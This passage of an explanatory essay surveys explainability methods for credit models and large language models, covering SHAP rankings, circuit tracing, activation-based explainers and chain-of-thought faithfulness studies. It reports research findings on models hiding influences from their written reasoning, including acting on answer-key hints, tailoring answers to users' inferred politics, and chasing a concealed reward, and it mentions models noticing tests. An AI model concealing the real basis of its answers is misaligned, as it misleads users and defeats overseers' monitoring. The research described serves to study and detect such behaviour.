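Lenders and employers who have to explain their decisions may want to know which explanation method to use. Sovrano and colleagues scored ten methods against technical criteria they derived from articles of the AI Act. For Article 86, the overall score is the average of faithfulness, robustness (how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly) and sparsity (how few features it uses). The table applies their published formula to four methods. DiCE is the counterfactual method that looks for varied solutions.

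| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the articles on instructions, human oversight and technical documentation. The rankings stayed the same when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2. But the researchers based the underlying ratings on their own judgement of the literature, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

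More importantly, none of the criteria measures whether an explanation helps anyone challenge a decision. SHAP could accurately attribute a refusal to two recorded late payments that never happened. DiCE scores lower, but it shows how different data would change the result, which is the kind of information the CJEU suggested in CK's case. The ranking is more useful for an engineer choosing a method for a company's files than for working out what a refused applicant needs.

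### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Górski thinks choosing a different method would not be enough to solve the problem. Technical explanations can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally meets transparency rules but the customer learns nothing useful. In earlier experiments, lawyers who saw text with highlighted words, a common output of LIME and similar methods, were unsure how to interpret it. They were used to facts, evidence and arguments. Górski expects consumers to get even less from a list of weights.

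Górski distinguishes between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, so that a higher court can check the reasoning. Nobody expects the judge to describe the neural activity or moods that led to the verdict. If a judge relies on an expert, the judgment can't merely report that the expert has decided. He thinks a bank that uses an external credit score should meet a similar standard.

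A justification given to the refused applicant might state that two payments were more than 30 days late, that the lender's policy treats this as a sign of risk, and that past loans support the policy. The applicant could dispute each of these statements. Similarly, under European guidelines quoted by Górski, organisations should explain which categories of data they use, why these are relevant, and how they built the profile, including any statistics. Such an explanation comes closer to a transparent learning process than a SHAP chart does.

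The proposal's weakness is that a good justification can be false. If the network refused the applicant because of a postcode, an employee could still write a convincing letter about late payments. Judges can rationalise too, but they at least make the decision themselves, whereas the employee would be defending a model's decision. The applicant can read the justification, but a court or regulator also needs a faithful technical explanation to check that the stated reasons match what the model did.

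### Defending explanation rights

Some critics would abandon individual explanations or give them a much smaller role. Huang and Grote describe two main objections. One is that a right to explanation imposes a double standard, because companies and public bodies often don't explain their ordinary decisions in such detail. The other is that laypeople lack the knowledge to use the explanations, which may also miss what made the difference to the decision. Proposed alternatives include studying a model's effects on society and having independent institutions certify it, much as regulators approve medicines.

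The double-standard objection is weak for loans, at least in the United States, where a lender must give reasons whether a person or a model refused the applicant. The objection about knowledge is stronger, as Yaojun's example shows. But certification can't replace a right to challenge individual decisions. A certified model that is right 95% of the time is wrong about one person in 20, and that person may be the only one with the evidence to prove the error. Huang and Grote object that the alternatives give people no part in correcting decisions about themselves.

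CK's case supports Huang and Grote. The explanation she received was poor, but it reported a very good credit standing alongside a refusal, and this contradiction gave a court reason to doubt the agency's account. She could see that something was wrong without knowing about machine learning, but she needed a regulator, several courts and years of persistence to challenge it. This is why Huang and Grote's caseworkers may matter more than a better explanation method. They leave open how much such help should cost, though it is easier to justify for a mortgage than for a €10-a-month phone contract.

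## Does the definition fit large language models?

*Large language models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and return text, whereas the lender's network takes in a few named features and returns one number. A language model splits the input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

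People can read the input, but inside the model each token becomes a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers, called *activations*. The training data are also too large for anyone to read. A bank's staff could check 50,000 loan records, but a large language model is trained on trillions of words. Tools that trace an answer to its training text find passages with matching wording, but they don't show that those passages caused the answer.

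Attribution methods such as SHAP explain one output number at a time. If a model reads a loan application of 1,000 tokens and writes an assessment of 200, a full set of attributions has 200,000 values, one for each pair of input and output tokens. Even for a single output token, the values often explain little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it continued with "basketball". An attribution might show that "Jordan" and "sport" mattered, which most readers would have guessed, but it wouldn't show how the model got from the name to a sport that the prompt never mentions.

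### A replacement model with more readable parts

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to show these intermediate steps. Most language models alternate between *attention*, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which process the information at each token. The researchers left attention unchanged and trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a *cross-layer transcoder*.

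The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces its own input. At layer l it calculates

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = D¹ˡ a¹ + D²ˡ a² + … + Dˡˡ aˡ

Here xˡ is the list of activations that enters the layer, and Eˡ is a table of weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves a short list of active features, aˡ. The tables D turn features into a prediction ŷˡ of the MLP's output. A feature found at layer 3 can contribute to the output of layer 3 and of every later layer, which shortens the chains of steps people have to follow. Training minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

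Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor guide to any particular answer.

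The researchers therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add a correction for every remaining error. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

Researchers use this adjusted model to draw a graph of how the active features affect each other and the output. Removing the less important features typically makes the graph ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can remain, so people name the features and group similar ones by hand.

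One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the sum at around 92. Others use only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95.

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. The features for the size of the sum hardly changed. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would fail, though not always the exact result.

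The graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why, because they leave out how the model computes where to direct its attention. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced software for other researchers, that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

Of the methods for language models, this one fits the definition best, since researchers train a secondary model to imitate parts of the primary one. Its features are only partly understandable. "Ends in 6" is clear, but one feature in the Michael Jordan graph responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The researchers describe in detail how they trained the transcoder, so its learning process is fairly transparent. But the graph doesn't show how Haiku's training led it to add numbers this way.

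### Language models that describe other models

Naming millions of features by hand is impractical, so researchers began to use language models for the job. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe each neuron of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. They scored the descriptions in three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some texts along with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
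2. Give GPT-4 only the description and a text, and ask it to predict the activations.
3. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

A description scores well if it makes the neuron predictable. Most scored poorly, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Newer explainers receive the activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, a researcher might ask what language a text is in. The prompt contains this question and some placeholder tokens, where the software inserts the activations.

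*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a warning from the method's developers that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points to the opposite problem of blind spots, where an oracle fails to describe particular concepts in the activations.

An oracle's training also requires questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on inside a model nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by scoring descriptions in another way. They start with two copies of the model they want to explain. One copy learns to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The score is

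1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. After initial training on summaries written by Claude, the pair scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped Anthropic find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

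But many of the descriptions' claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique, reports that for Opus 4.6 the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about people or things in it, and 24% of claims about details. The critique also describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one explainer trained normally and another that started from deliberately false summaries.

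| Initial training | Reconstruction score | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The explainers had almost the same reconstruction scores, although one produced hardly any plausible claims. This is possibly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may provide much of the information needed for the reconstruction. The experiment used one small model and little training data, and Anthropic's explainer for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims. But the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description is true.

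### Does the explainer need explaining?

These explainers are as opaque as the models they describe, and often begin as copies of them. If a bank can't rely on a neural network because nobody understands how it works, explaining it with a second network of the same kind seems to raise the same problem. One could train a third model to explain the second, but that model would need explaining too.

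The best reply is that people can test a description without understanding how the explainer produced it. The researchers' search for faulty training data was such a test, because it could have failed to find any.

Researchers can also use descriptions to make predictions. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 sometimes indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, even when its answer didn't mention this. If the descriptions are right, such signs should become rarer when the conversation looks more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. In all eleven, the signs became rarer or stayed equally common, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

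A stronger test is to intervene. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, about grabbing a carrot, the description suggested that it was preparing to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

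This reply works for descriptions that someone has tested. An untested description is no more reliable than the explainer is on average, so given the error rates above, it is best treated as a hypothesis to test. Unlike an engineer, a refused loan applicant can't test it.

Under a broad definition, these explainers count as secondary models because they generate material for an explanation, although they don't imitate the primary model's decisions. They easily meet the requirement of understandable features because they write ordinary sentences, but a clear sentence can be false, so the requirement guarantees little. The Qwen experiment is a good argument for the other requirement, a transparent learning process. One explainer was trained on false summaries, and someone who knew the two reconstruction scores would have no reason to distrust it unless they also knew how it was trained.

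### The model's own account of its reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it for one. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In both cases, the same model produces the answer and the explanation, so there is no secondary model.

The account could be wrong, and researchers often test this by adding a hint:

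1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a failure on this test as a shortcut, in which the hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same. The hint should affect the reasoning, which should then determine the answer.

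*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

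| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The exact rates are uncertain. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and a different method of judging raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The wording of the hints also affects the rate. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but cites an earlier test with less explicit hints in which the rate was 39%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge.

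People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant who receives a letter from such a model may therefore not learn of a factor that the bank could find in the reasoning.

Hints in exam questions are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic situation, in which a model comes across signs of the user's preferences. For instance, the model might have to give a view on a county vote about resettling refugees after seeing that the user is liberal or conservative. This information came from either the user's message or a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. Sometimes it was a plain summary of the preference, and sometimes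 the model had to infer the preference from raw messages or browsing records.

Gema and colleagues measured how often models that gave an answer matching the preference recorded in their reasoning a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same wording came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between tools and user messages.

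Some answers probably matched the cue by coincidence, because each question had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the same model took no firm position without the cue. The result matters for a bank whose AI assistant searches its files. If the assistant finds an email in which a manager expresses doubts about applicants from one district, it could base its assessment on the email but mention only debt in its reasoning.

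In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, and a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it, for example by making the model write more arguments for the hinted option. They also took answers whose reasoning didn't mention the hint and replaced that reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, which means the reasoning had helped to produce those answers.

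Zaman and Srivastava also generated many samples for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one small model, but it stayed below 50% for two others. They take the increase with more samples as a sign of incompleteness. But if all questions were alike, a chance of about 13% per sample would be enough to reach 90% over 16 samples (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9), so a user who sees one answer would usually not learn about the hint. For hints hidden in data or formatting, extra samples made little difference.

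The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is still valid. When reasoning leaves out a hint, the rest of it may be true. But if the missing factor changed the answer, someone checking for bias or manipulation needs to know about it.

Written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases, but also that models often keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

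Other methods can sometimes find what the reasoning omits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, and when the researchers used edited descriptions to change "reward" to "penalty" in those activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

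The definition of XAI examined here excludes a language model's explanation of its own answer, because no secondary model produces it. This is awkward, since that is probably the explanation most users see. It is written in terms they understand, but they couldn't tell from a description of how the model learned whether the explanation is true.

### Can an explanation be both accurate and comprehensible?

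A more general argument would apply to all of these methods. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions of advanced AI systems, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. He also argues that explanations become harder to understand as they become more accurate.

Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that assesses mortgage applications using 100 features. Listing every feature and weight would give an accurate but useless explanation. Naming only the top two features would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

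Yampolskiy argues that this is unavoidable by comparing an explanation to a compressed file. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every file without losing information. For instance, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least two of the eight would have to share a short version. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no shorter explanation that is fully accurate.

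The argument about comprehension starts from human limits. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a correct explanation may still be too long or complex for even the most intelligent person to understand. Any neural network can in principle be rewritten as a huge decision tree of if-statements, which people could read but not understand.

Yampolskiy accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are explainable and comprehensible. His claim is mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

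The point about human limits is convincing for complete explanations of very large models. The compression argument is weaker because it proves that some strings can't be shortened, but not that this is true of trained networks' decisions. Networks learn regularities, which make compression possible. For example, a few groups of features account for much of how Haiku gets 95 when adding two numbers.

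The mortgage example also equates accuracy with completeness. A counterfactual such as "an income of 45,000 would have been enough" can be entirely accurate and easy to understand, although it leaves out nearly everything about how the network works. Yampolskiy could point out that this isn't a full explanation, but the applicant may not need one.

How much an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. When Anthropic's engineers needed to know why a model was answering in Russian, a few partly unreliable descriptions were enough to lead them to the faulty data. Yampolskiy concedes that an explanation's usefulness depends on who is trying to understand it. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that a faithful explanation can still be too coarse to provide much insight.

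Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the purpose is to rule something out. A partial explanation can show that a model used a manager's email, but it can't rule out other hidden influences. A regulator who wants assurance that a very capable system will never deceive its users needs something much closer to a complete explanation. Yampolskiy also warns that an advanced system could produce believable lies tailored to each listener. People would then need checks that don't depend on the system's own account, such as interventions on its activations, and would have to understand the results.
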